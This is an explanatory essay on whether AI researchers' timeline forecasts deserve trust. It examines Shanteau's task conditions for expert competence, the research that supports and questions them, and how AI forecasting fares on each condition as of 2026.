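# Shanteau's Conditions for Expert Competence and the Reliability of AI Timeline Forecasts

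## What is the argument against trusting AI researchers' timelines?

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau published a list of task features associated with good or poor expert judgment. He argued that competence depends largely on the task, so the same training can serve a professional well on one kind of question and badly on another. Between 2012 and 2014 a few researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI applied the list to predictions of when machines will match human thinking. They concluded that there is little reason to expect AI researchers to be good at making these predictions.

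An AI timeline prediction is a statement of when a given level of AI will exist, given either as a date ("2040") or as a probability by a date ("a 50% chance by 2040"). In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), who first made the argument, had in mind "a machine capable of human-comparable cognitive performance", which is roughly what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Surveys define human-level AI in several other ways, so 2040 in one survey and 2060 in another may be answers to different questions.

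People want these dates so that they can plan. A ministry that expects human-level AI in ten years would plan differently from one that expects it in a hundred. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, count researchers' predictions as an important source of evidence for decision-makers in companies, universities and governments. There are also few alternatives. Anyone can project computer speeds from past trends, but using those projections to date human-level AI requires a judgment about how much speed is enough. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) pointed out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that this is an expert judgment.

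*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the median dates for human-level AI from one set of surveys of AI researchers. The medians were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

People who build AI systems may not be good at predicting when future ones will arrive. One commenter on the guide compared them to bakers. Excellent bakers know something about where the cake industry is going, but the commenter expected someone with a background in forecasting to predict it better. The comparison is a bit unfair because AI researchers have important information that outsiders lack, as a reply in the same discussion conceded. Another commenter doubted that anybody is good at forecasting this sort of thing. If that's right, no other experts would be more reliable.

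Armstrong (2012), in his conference talk *How We're Predicting AI*, gave a more specific reason. He distinguished "grind", work whose length a manager can estimate from similar past projects, such as the next blockbuster film, from "insight", an idea that nobody has had yet. He asked whether anyone could guess when someone would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem then open for a century and a half. Researchers learn a good deal about grind from years of building systems, but very little about when a missing idea will turn up. Armstrong complained that many predictors treated a problem of insight as grind. They worked out when computers would match the brain on some measure and assumed that human-level AI would follow. The strength of this argument depends largely on whether human-level AI needs new ideas. If money and computing power are enough, people inside the field are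 in a much better position to predict when it will arrive.

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, famously misjudged how quickly the field would progress. They included people who had designed working computers and knew at first hand what the machines could do, yet they thought that ten men could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Armstrong and colleagues judged that this would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time, and that it was wildly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, foresaw many of the field's difficulties in 1965, though he went too far in suggesting that computers might be near their limit. These two cases can't establish a rule, but they do show that technical mastery doesn't guarantee good forecasts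 and that people without it can sometimes make them.

### Who made the argument

Two organisations produced nearly all of this work. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area that was called the Singularity Institute until 2013.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute published a paper in a University of West Bohemia conference volume. Armstrong presented the same work at that year's Singularity Summit. The paper has a table of task features, which they credit to Shanteau and to a 2009 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. In the talk, Armstrong named only Shanteau. A 2014 paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh repeats the table and adds case studies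 of five famous predictions, including Dartmouth and Dreyfus.

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala saw strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any timeline prediction. Two years later Armstrong and colleagues went further, writing that timeline predictions in general contain "little useful information". Yet the same paper allows that in a field as hard as AI, judgment formed over years of related work may be the best tool available. Both claims can be true, since the best available tool may still be a poor one. The paper also warns non-experts against confidently dismissing such judgment.

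Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director from 2011 to 2015, also wrote on the subject, with Anna Salamon in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) and then alone in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013). He wrote the later essay after several commentators offered dates in the same week, including Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones*, who expected AIs as smart as humans by 2040. Muehlhauser gave several reasons for uncertainty. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, mentions three in its *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*: surveys are unreliable, hardware trends are insufficient without software, and software may progress in jumps.

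Muehlhauser also drew on research about expertise. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he held that experts are characteristically bad at this kind of task, and appealed to extensive research on what makes people better at prediction. He advised against being confident that human-level AI was less than 30 years away, or that it was more than a hundred years away. Most of the argument would hold even if Shanteau's list were worthless. If the people who answer surveys are unusually optimistic, for example, their dates are suspect whatever psychologists have found about feedback. Armstrong and Sotala relied on the list much more heavily.

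### The argument in five steps

Laid out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. How accurately experts judge depends mainly on the task.
2. Certain features of a task, such as whether feedback is available, predict how accurate they will be.
3. Predicting AI timelines lacks nearly all of the helpful features.
4. So the dates that AI researchers give deserve little trust as expert judgment.
5. So everyone's uncertainty about the date should be wider.

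The argument's first step is a general claim about people, that the nature of the task affects expert performance more than other factors do. Armstrong and colleagues present this as the main result of several decades of research. One could test it by comparing the same professionals across different tasks, and different professions on similar tasks. The claim would be wrong if accuracy tracked a person's talent or years of experience across tasks.

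The second step needs a stricter test, in which someone rates a set of tasks on the proposed features before measuring the experts' accuracy. Otherwise, anyone who already knows which experts did badly can easily find a feature to blame. The table lists ten features. In the talk, Armstrong picked out three (agreement among experts, whether the problem splits into parts, and feedback) and described feedback as "towering above all else".

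Even if the features do predict accuracy, the table has no numbers, so it can't show how much harder AI timelines are to predict than other things. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* acknowledges this limitation and suggests starting from a rough idea of how well people predict things in general, then correcting it downward. Nobody knows how large that correction should be. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* repeats the argument from task features and adds that the project has not investigated how accurate "poor" is.

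The third step is to go through the features one at a time. Armstrong and Sotala found only one that clearly favoured AI predictions, which was that people expect and allow some errors. They thought the lack of feedback was dire, since nobody had ever built a human-level AI and most predictors would never learn whether their guesses were any good. Other features were harder to apply. For example, they left open whether a prediction about human-level AI is about things, which experts tend to judge well, or about behaviour, which they tend to judge badly. They also accepted that an individual can improve the odds by breaking the problem into parts or by making interim predictions to check, and were surprised by how few predictors had done either.

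The fourth step removes only the extra credit a date gets because an AI researcher gave it. The researcher's reasons, such as a well-built model of progress, still count. Armstrong and Sotala recommended judging a non-expert's prediction as if it had come from someone else entirely, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and step four in effect extends that treatment to dates that AI researchers give without reasons. The step doesn't give readers more reason to trust their own guesses. Armstrong told the audience that their guess was probably as good as an expert's, "which is bad".

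The natural test is whether AI researchers have predicted better than informed outsiders, or a simple rule of thumb, on questions that now have answers. Armstrong and Sotala looked for signs of skill in a database of 95 past timeline predictions. However, their finding that experts and non-experts predict alike came from a spreadsheet error, as Katja Grace explained in AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. A questioner at the Summit suggested also checking how predictors fared on similar problems in other fields that were eventually solved. Armstrong answered that this was a very good idea and that they hadn't done it, mainly because they lacked convenient data.

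Step five doesn't automatically follow from step four. Someone who stops trusting experts might have other, quite precise evidence, or might already have held a very wide range. Armstrong argued separately for a wide range. He thought the best timeline predictions were those for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a model of it on a computer. Researchers had split that problem into parts and could explain why it was mostly long, tedious work. Even so, when his colleague Anders Sandberg simulated possible arrival dates, they spread over the entire century. If the best predictions are that uncertain, the others should be at least as uncertain.

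Armstrong meant uncertainty in both directions, since a crucial insight could also arrive tomorrow. His own 80% range was something like 5 to 100 years from 2012, or 2017 to 2112. The survey medians quoted earlier, 2022 for a 10% chance and 2075 for 90%, give an 80% range of 53 years, compared with Armstrong's 95. The comparison is rough, because medians pooled from many people are not quite the same as one person's range. Still, following his advice would have meant nearly doubling the spread. One could test that advice by counting how often actual outcomes have fallen inside the ranges AI researchers give.

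### Accuracy, calibration, consistency and agreement

These four are easy to mix up, and people often use evidence about one as evidence about another. Suppose three engineers each give every one of ten unfinished bridges a 90% chance of opening on time. A month later, someone asks them for the chance that each bridge opens late, and all three answer 10%. The engineers agree with one another, and each is consistent, meaning that they give the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question, but five of the ten bridges open late.

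Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The first three engineers' calibration is terrible, because they gave the bridges a 90% chance of opening on time and only half did. A fourth engineer, Ada, said 50% for every bridge. Ada's calibration is perfect, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict which bridges will open on time. A fifth engineer, Bruno, made more useful forecasts, giving 90% to the five bridges that opened on time and 10% to the five that didn't.

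Accuracy is how close a forecast is to what happened. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The first three engineers score 0.41, Ada scores 0.25, and Bruno, who agreed with none of the others, is by far the most accurate at 0.01.

Steps four and five are about accuracy and calibration, but much of Armstrong and Sotala's evidence was about agreement. Gaps of fifty years between experts' dates were common, which they took as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well. Dates that far apart can't all be close to the truth, and an outsider who can't tell which expert to believe gets little from any of them. But the group might still include an expert like Bruno. A consensus on 2040 also wouldn't have shown that 2040 was right, just as the first three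 engineers' agreement didn't get the bridges open.

A researcher's timelines can be consistent without being accurate. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, a chapter on the psychology of expertise, distinguishes accurate performance from "low noise" performance, which varies little from trial to trial. A researcher who answers 2040 to a question and 2070 to the same question worded differently has given at least one bad answer, but answering 2040 both times would show only that the researcher is consistent.

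Measuring calibration takes many events, but human-level AI can arrive only once. If someone gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, neither outcome will prove them wrong. Any check on AI researchers' calibration therefore has to use smaller, nearer events and assume that skill at forecasting those carries over to human-level AI.

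## What are Shanteau's conditions, and how well supported are they?

By the early 1990s, two groups of psychologists had studied experts for decades and reached opposite conclusions. Researchers on judgment and decision-making mostly thought experts were overrated. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, trace that view to a 1954 monograph by the psychologist Paul Meehl. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only some of the information the clinicians had.

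Cognitive scientists thought much better of experts. Their work started with chess, where Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that grandmasters quickly spotted the most promising moves, which mediocre players often didn't consider. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that decision researchers and cognitive scientists disagreed because they had studied different fields, and that both groups were right about the people they had studied. Decision researchers had looked mainly at fields such as clinical psychology, where experts judge human behaviour, while cognitive scientists had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the objects of study are static.

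### Five parts of competence

Shanteau called his proposal the Theory of Expert Competence. According to the theory, an expert's competence depends on five things:

1. enough knowledge of the domain
2. the psychological traits that go with being an expert
3. the cognitive skills to make tough decisions
4. the ability to use appropriate decision strategies
5. a task with suitable characteristics

Four of these factors describe the person, and the fifth is the task. Shanteau devoted the paper to the task because he thought earlier researchers had neglected it. If he was right, a knowledgeable and level-headed person with good methods can still judge badly when the task is unsuitable. But the list doesn't rank the task above the other four factors. The argument against AI researchers' timelines starts from the claim that the task matters more, which is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

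Shanteau also reviewed the evidence on individual professions. Kahneman and Klein list eleven in which he found real expertise: livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Seven did poorly: stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some of their duties well and others badly.

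### The ten task features

Shanteau then looked for features that separated the tasks experts did well from the tasks they did badly. He arrived at ten pairs.

| Linked to good performance | Linked to poor performance |
|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Stimuli that keep changing |
| Decisions about things | Judgments of behaviour |
| Experts agree on stimuli | Experts see the stimuli differently |
| More predictable problems | Outcomes that are harder to predict |
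| Some errors expected | Little allowance for errors |
| Repetitive tasks | One-off tasks |
| Feedback available | No feedback |
| Objective analysis available | Nothing but subjective analysis |
| Problem decomposable | Problem that can't be split into parts |
| Decision aids common | Few decision aids |

"Stimuli" here means whatever the expert is looking at. A soil sample stays the same while a soil judge examines it, but a company's prospects can change while a stockbroker is still reading its accounts. The second row is about what the expert has to judge. A grain inspector judges grain, whereas a court judge deciding whether to release a defendant has to guess what that person will do, which the decision itself may change.

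Agreement on stimuli means that experts start from the same facts. Accountants share rules about what counts as income, so two of them can find the same facts in a ledger, but two psychiatrists may listen to one patient and disagree about which remarks are symptoms. Predictability is the extent to which the outcome depends on things one could know beforehand. Astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead, while college admissions officers have to predict how teenagers will do over several years, when much of what will affect the result hasn't happened yet.

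The row on errors links better performance to work where people tolerate some mistakes. Professionals who must not be seen making a mistake have a reason to hide their errors or play safe. An insurer expects to lose money on some policies, so an analyst can misjudge a customer without disgrace. Mistakes are often less acceptable in medicine. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, gives the example of doctors who practise defensively to avoid lawsuits and so tend to over-diagnose and over-treat.

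Repetition and feedback together let people learn from experience. Chess masters often meet similar positions, but in law and clinical psychology, according to Bolger, each problem is different enough to make general rules hard to learn. A test pilot finds out within seconds whether the aircraft responds as expected. A personnel selector may find out how the people hired performed, but never how the rejected candidates would have done.

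The last three rows concern methods. Soil judges can check their opinions against objective laboratory measurements, but psychiatry has few standards of that kind. A mathematician can split a proof into lemmas and check them one at a time, but an intelligence analyst who wants to know whether a government will fall can't add up the separate causes, because each may set off another. Insurance analysts have tables of past claims as decision aids. Clinical psychologists had Meehl's formulas from 1954, but Kahneman and Klein note that professionals often resist such tools.

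A profession can change some of these features by keeping records so that its members get feedback, agreeing on definitions, developing tests and decision aids, looking for ways to split up its problems, and no longer punishing honest mistakes. It can't change others, since judges have to assess people rather than things and investors have to deal with changing markets. Predictability is also mostly outside a profession's control, although better instruments sometimes reveal previously hidden cues. Weather forecasters face much the same atmosphere as they did a century ago, but they now have satellites and computer models. A profession has partial control over repetition. Pilots rarely face real emergencies, for example, but they can practise them in a simulator.

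Shanteau pointed out that fields move towards the left-hand column as they improve, which makes the table harder to interpret. If skilled people invent decision aids and agree on standards, these features are partly results of expertise, and finding them in a successful profession doesn't show that they produced its success. Early steelmaking, for example, would have had most of the features in the right-hand column, but some blacksmiths were presumably much better than others even before the measurements and standards came.

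### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from opposite sides of the dispute that Shanteau had tried to settle. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying how intuition goes wrong in experiments, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

They adopted Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. Their best example is a group of nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. When researchers took them through particular incidents, the nurses described a range of cues. Some were not yet in the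 nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

If intuition is recognition, it needs something to recognise, so Kahneman and Klein's first condition is an environment with valid cues. They call an environment "high-validity" if there are stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and what happens next. Outcomes in such an environment can still be uncertain. Poker qualifies because a skilled player reliably finds better bets, even though many of them lose. The second condition is a chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

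Either condition can fail without the other. Traders get plenty of practice and quick results, but if public information reliably showed that a stock would rise, other buyers would already have pushed up its price. By contrast, the collapse of a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding follows ordinary physics and may well give warning signs, but firefighters haven't had the chance to learn them.

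Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked". His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) repeats a milder example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn. A busy waiter guesses which customers will tip badly, gives them poor service, gets poor tips, and concludes that he is a good judge of customers.

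A formula from a related line of research shows how the two conditions combine. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *Noise and SJT*, give it in simplified form:

r_a ≈ G × R_e × R_s

Here r_a is the correlation between a person's judgments and what happens. R_e measures how well the available cues can predict the outcome, and R_s measures how consistently the person uses them. G measures how closely the person's weighting of the cues matches the weighting that best predicts the outcome.

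Suppose a judge has 0.9 for both G and R_s. On a task with an R_e of 0.9, the judge's correlation with the truth is about 0.73. If R_e is 0.3, it falls to about 0.24, and even a flawless judge using the same cues could get no higher than 0.3. Practice and feedback can improve G and R_s but not R_e. Because the terms multiply, a high value for one can't make up for a near-zero value for another. Kahneman and Klein similarly hold that skilled intuition needs both of their conditions.

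### Expertise in parts

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for real skill at some of a profession's tasks but little or none at others. They think this is normal. Auditors, for example, may be good with "hard" data such as the money that customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a firm will do well commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced.

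We therefore have to apply the ten features to tasks, even though Shanteau's lists name whole professions. Physicists are listed among the good performers because they are good at physics. A physicist who predicts when the first commercial fusion plant will open is doing a different task, with different cues and much less practice.

Professionals often can't tell where their skill ends. Kahneman was particularly interested in people who get good feedback on short-term judgments and then make long-term ones with the same confidence, although feedback on those is late, sparse and ambiguous. He had experienced something similar as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, when he assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew how each one would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted. The experts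 Klein studied seemed less prone to this. He found that weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to give opinions outside their own area.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and not every expert judgment is intuitive. An astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse correctly the first time, without any practice at eclipses, if other observations have already tested the theory behind the calculation. So when a task fails the two conditions, we have good reason to distrust an expert's hunch about it. That reason doesn't apply to an explicit model, because other people can check its parts, though it does apply to any part that rests on a hunch.

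### What Tetlock found

Apart from picking stocks, Kahneman and Klein's main example of a task with no valid cues is long-term political forecasting. They relied on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Kahneman and Klein took his results to show that these experts did no better than "untrained readers of newspapers". They blamed the environment, arguing that large historical developments are too complex to forecast and that the task is "simply impossible". As an example, they argued that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female, but that nobody could say how.

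Tetlock compared specialists with other professionals who were answering questions outside their own fields, and found hardly any difference. He concluded that attentive readers of a good newspaper would probably do as well as the specialists, though he didn't test a sample of ordinary newspaper readers. He did test undergraduates who had read short briefings, and they did clearly worse than the professionals. Some knowledge of politics evidently helped, but additional knowledge stopped helping long before a person became a specialist.

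Tetlock also found that "foxes", experts who drew on many small ideas, were consistently more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea. Simple rules that projected the recent past forward beat both groups, and more elaborate statistical models did better still. These differences in accuracy could not have arisen if political events had been entirely unpredictable from the information available. Long-term politics is therefore a low-validity environment, and Kahneman and Klein went too far in calling it even approximately zero-validity.

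The environment may not be the only reason Tetlock's experts forecast poorly. Most political commentators make vague predictions that nobody scores, so his experts had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Either missing cues or missing feedback could explain their failure, and his study can't separate the two. The difference matters a lot in practice, because better feedback can't make up for missing cues. The finding that specialists got little out of their specialist knowledge holds under either explanation.

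### How Shanteau built the table

Shanteau drew up the table from existing studies, so he already knew which professions had done well when he looked for the features that set them apart. A stricter test would rate new tasks against the table first and measure the experts' performance afterwards. None of the studies below did this for the whole table.

The lists of professions are also too short to show which features matter. Ten features with two values each allow 1,024 combinations, and Shanteau had only 18 professions that fell clearly on one side or the other. The features tend to occur together. A task that people repeat every day usually produces feedback, and someone has usually built a tool for it. If soil judges have nearly every feature in the left-hand column and psychiatrists have nearly every feature in the right-hand one, comparing them can't show which features make the difference.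 The ten features may be two or three under different names, which is roughly what Kahneman and Klein's shorter list implies.

The table also has no rule for combining its rows. Stockbrokers make the same kind of decision every day, find out quickly what the price did, can measure the result objectively and have plenty of software to help them. They would get about half of the good features on a simple count, yet they're on the poor list, presumably mostly because share prices are so hard to predict. Test pilots are on the good list even though an aircraft in flight is a highly dynamic stimulus and there is little tolerance for errors. Shanteau's own lists therefore suggest that some bad features do much more harm than others, whereas a simple count weights them all equally.

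### Tests of the idea

The best evidence that tasks matter more than people comes from weather forecasting. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, 1997) analysed forecasts of temperature and precipitation. The forecasters were highly accurate and agreed closely with one another. They beat an operational forecasting model and did about as well as a linear regression, a statistical formula that gives each cue a fixed weight. Accuracy generally differed much more between tasks than between forecasters, and a task's predictability was an excellent guide to how accurate its forecasts were. Stewart and colleagues attributed the forecasters' success partly to good information and partly to guidance from a computer model, which corresponds to Shanteau's row on decision aids.

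This supports the theory, but the comparison was narrow. If everyone in a study is a competent forecaster, differences between people will look small, and adding beginners would probably have made them larger. We also can't learn much about ten features across all professions from two kinds of forecast within one profession. Kahneman and Klein cite the same study for a wider contrast, that forecasters do better on routine temperature and precipitation than on hail. The same people do worse when the task changes, as Shanteau would have predicted. But hail is rarer as well as harder to predict, so even this contrast doesn't isolate the effect of one feature.

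Camerer and Johnson, in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, offered a rival explanation of the puzzle that Shanteau started from. They pointed out that decision researchers had mostly measured how well experts performed, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied how experts think. An expert might reason in a far more sophisticated way than a beginner and still predict no better, so both groups could be right even about the same person. This probably explains part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because Stewart and colleagues' weather study measured performance, as decision researchers do, and found that it was excellent.

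A third possibility is that researchers made experts look bad by giving them the wrong tests. In a 1994 review, which Wright and colleagues summarise, Fergus Bolger and George Wright counted six studies in which experts had performed well and nine in which they had performed poorly. They explained the pattern with two properties of the task. "Ecological validity" is how closely the test resembles the expert's normal work, including the form in which the expert has to answer. "Learnability" is how well people can learn to make good judgments at the task, given the available data, models and feedback. Bolger and Wright concluded that experts do well only when both are high.

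Learnability largely overlaps with Shanteau's conditions on feedback and objective analysis, so the review partly supports him. Ecological validity is a new point, and it weakens some of the evidence against the professions he listed as performing poorly. A clinician who does badly on an artificial questionnaire may be better with real patients. However, Bolger and Wright also worked backwards from known results, and they had only fifteen studies. Bolger warned elsewhere that many studies of expertise used very small samples, which makes it easy to miss a real difference between experts and beginners.

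Repetition and available feedback are evidently not enough to produce good calibration if people aren't trying to learn. Wright and colleagues describe research on blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands each working week. When asked how often certain types of hand come up, the dealers were no better calibrated than anyone else. The researchers suggested that dealers have no reason to pay attention, since the outcome doesn't affect how they do their job. Bridge players do have a reason, and a separate study found that they were very well calibrated.

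Other results fit poorly with the first two rows of the table. Wright and colleagues report good calibration in forecasts of interest rates and horse races, which are changeable and depend heavily on behaviour. They also report poor calibration among judges of maize in a 1923 study, even though ears of maize are static. These are single studies, some very old, and they measured only calibration, but they suggest that the conditions in those rows matter less than practice with clear results.

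Life insurance is also hard to classify. Insurance analysts are on Shanteau's good list, but Bolger gives life underwriting, the job of deciding whom to insure and at what price, as an example of work without usable feedback. A customer may die 20 years into a 25-year policy, long after the underwriter has moved on. In 2002, Wright and two colleagues asked underwriters and students how likely various potentially fatal events were, and how often those events killed the people they happened to. Both groups put the events in roughly the right order and overestimated the risks. The underwriters' direct estimates were no better than the students'. The underwriters did better when asked how many times deadlier one event was than another, but they made the same general errors as the students.

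How underwriters are trained may help explain this. Employers assess junior underwriters by how closely their judgments match those of senior colleagues. Trainees therefore learn to agree with their seniors, even when the seniors are wrong.

In clinical psychology, long experience seems to add very little to accuracy. Bolger cites a 1989 review of more than fifty comparisons between clinical psychologists and novices. Training made people more accurate, but further years of practice had almost no effect, so graduate students did as well as experienced clinicians. Kahneman and Klein's second condition predicts this result where feedback is poor. Bolger suggested that there may not be much more to learn, because the task itself allows only limited accuracy.

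Shanteau's table is about how well experts perform, but someone choosing between an expert and an amateur also needs to know how much better the expert is. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* describes an experiment based on the prediction that experts' lead over novices is largest on moderately structured problems and smallest at both extremes. This makes sense, since a novice can follow the procedure when a problem is very well structured, and nobody has much to go on when it has no structure. On a problem in the middle range, the experts chose fewer but more useful pieces of information and made more accurate judgments than the novices. If the prediction is right, experts can be most accurate on the tasks where their lead over novices is smallest.

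Later reviewers have mostly accepted the general idea. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus that expertise in decision-making exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, attribute low skill in some professions to outcomes that are hard to measure, poor feedback, and a lack of accurate assessment tools or decision aids. Their paper is also a review, so it shows that researchers still find these features useful for explaining differences between professions, but it doesn't provide a new test of them. Support is strongest for predictability and feedback, which nearly everyone in this literature includes, and much weaker for the row on expected errors.

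### Who counts as an expert

Shanteau defined experts as people whom their profession recognises as having the skills to perform at the highest level. This definition works reasonably well where colleagues can see the results. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters who say a fire wouldn't have spread so far if a different captain had been there. The definition works badly where results are hard to see, because reputation then depends on things like confidence or credentials.

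Larrick and Feiler prefer to reserve the word "expert" for people whose superior performance is reproducible. They point out that an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently about the stars without ever predicting anything correctly. On their definition, a profession whose members predict no better than novices has no experts in prediction. Shanteau's definition allows for experts who perform badly, which he needed to compare professions. But it leaves open whether a profession does badly because the task is too hard for anyone or because its members can't tell which of their colleagues are good at it. Some people can do better even when the average is poor, as Tetlock's foxes did.

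Shanteau's list of domains where experts perform well also has weak spots. Bolger cites a 1984 study, which Shanteau co-wrote, in which expert soil judges relied on materials in the samples that were irrelevant to the distinctions they were trying to make. The judges could easily have checked their opinions against objective measurements, so lack of feedback is a poor explanation. Bolger suggested that the irrelevant materials might matter in other common soil-judging tasks, or that the judges looked at them out of habit.

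In another paper, *Why Do Experts Disagree?*, Shanteau reported that livestock judges had a self-consistency of .96 but that agreement between judges was only .50. A judge who looked at the same animals again would give almost the same ratings, while a second judge might give quite different ones. This is weaker evidence against the row on agreement than it appears, because that row is about stimuli. Two judges could agree on what they see in a pig and still disagree about how much each feature should count.

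Disagreement on this scale doesn't prove that the judges are bad. Suppose each animal has a true quality, all the judges are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. The correlation between two judges is then the square of each judge's correlation with the truth, so agreement of .50 would mean an accuracy of about .71, which is respectable. If the judges share a prejudice, such as a liking for glossy coats, their accuracy is lower than that. There may also be no single true quality, since a breeder and a butcher want different things from an animal. Shanteau later helped to develop the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index for fields like this, where there is no right answer to check against. It assesses whether a judge is consistent and can tell different cases apart.

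## Which of the conditions does AI timeline forecasting meet?

Armstrong and colleagues placed AI prediction "strongly in the right column" of Shanteau's table, the column for poor performance. However, neither they nor Armstrong and Sotala published a verdict on every row. They commented on expected errors, feedback, and whether the judgments concern things or behaviour, and made some remarks about splitting up the problem and using models. We know only that they didn't consider the remaining rows clearly good.

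Here is the full list for a single task, naming the year in which human-level AI arrives.

| Helpful feature | Verdict in 2012–2014 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | No separate verdict | Poor: the best models can change within weeks |
| Decisions about things | Left open: AI might be a thing or behaviour | Mostly poor: the date depends partly on what companies and governments do |
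| Experts agree on stimuli | No verdict on stimuli, but experts disagreed widely about dates | Mixed: everyone can see published test scores, but few can see unreleased models |
| More predictable problems | Depends on whether AI needs new ideas | Poor: nobody knows which ideas are missing, if any |
| Some errors expected | Good: people expect and allow errors | Good: forecasters give probabilities and can revise them |
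| Repetitive tasks | No separate verdict | Poor: surveys repeat the question, but the event happens once |
| Feedback available | Poor: most predictors would never get any | Poor: only nearer questions give much feedback |
| Objective analysis available | No separate verdict, but almost no empirical evidence | Mixed: tests measure many abilities, but experts have no agreed test for the whole |
| Problem decomposable | Possible, but surprisingly few had tried | Mixed: forecasters can estimate parts, but the parts affect one another |
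| Decision aids common | No separate verdict, but simple models would help | Mixed: aids exist, but nobody can yet check them on this question |

AI timeline forecasting clearly does well on only one condition in the table, and that condition is one of the least supported in research on expertise. It does badly on predictability and feedback, which have the best support.

The stimuli can change substantially during a single survey. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel answered questions between 20 April and 11 May, including some about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The benchmark estimates the longest software task a model can complete, measured by the hours a human expert would need. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published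 a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Panellists who answered in the last few days therefore had quite different evidence from those who answered in the first week.

The row on things and behaviour is hard to apply because the question involves both. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that the vital questions about AI, including when someone will build it, all involve behaviour. They meant the machine's behaviour, whereas Shanteau mostly meant people's. But people's behaviour affects the date too. The 2026 panel's definition of AGI requires a system that is commercially available and costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A company could therefore delay "AGI" by not releasing a system or by not making it cheap enough to run.

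Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments), took human behaviour into account when he forecast the use of self-driving taxis. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he expected them to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. He thought the difference might come from the weight he gave to regulation and other practical barriers.

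Armstrong and Sotala's argument about objective analysis was strong in 2012. Nobody could run experiments on a machine that didn't exist, so they ranked AI predictions below those of the social sciences, though they admitted this was a bit harsh. Researchers can now run thousands of tests on real systems. But the panel's AGI question is settled when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists, not by a test, so the forecasters are partly predicting one another's opinions, somewhat like the junior underwriters who learned to match their seniors.

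The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on AGI before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Together these imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%), so the date at which the overall chance reaches 50% is later than 2050.

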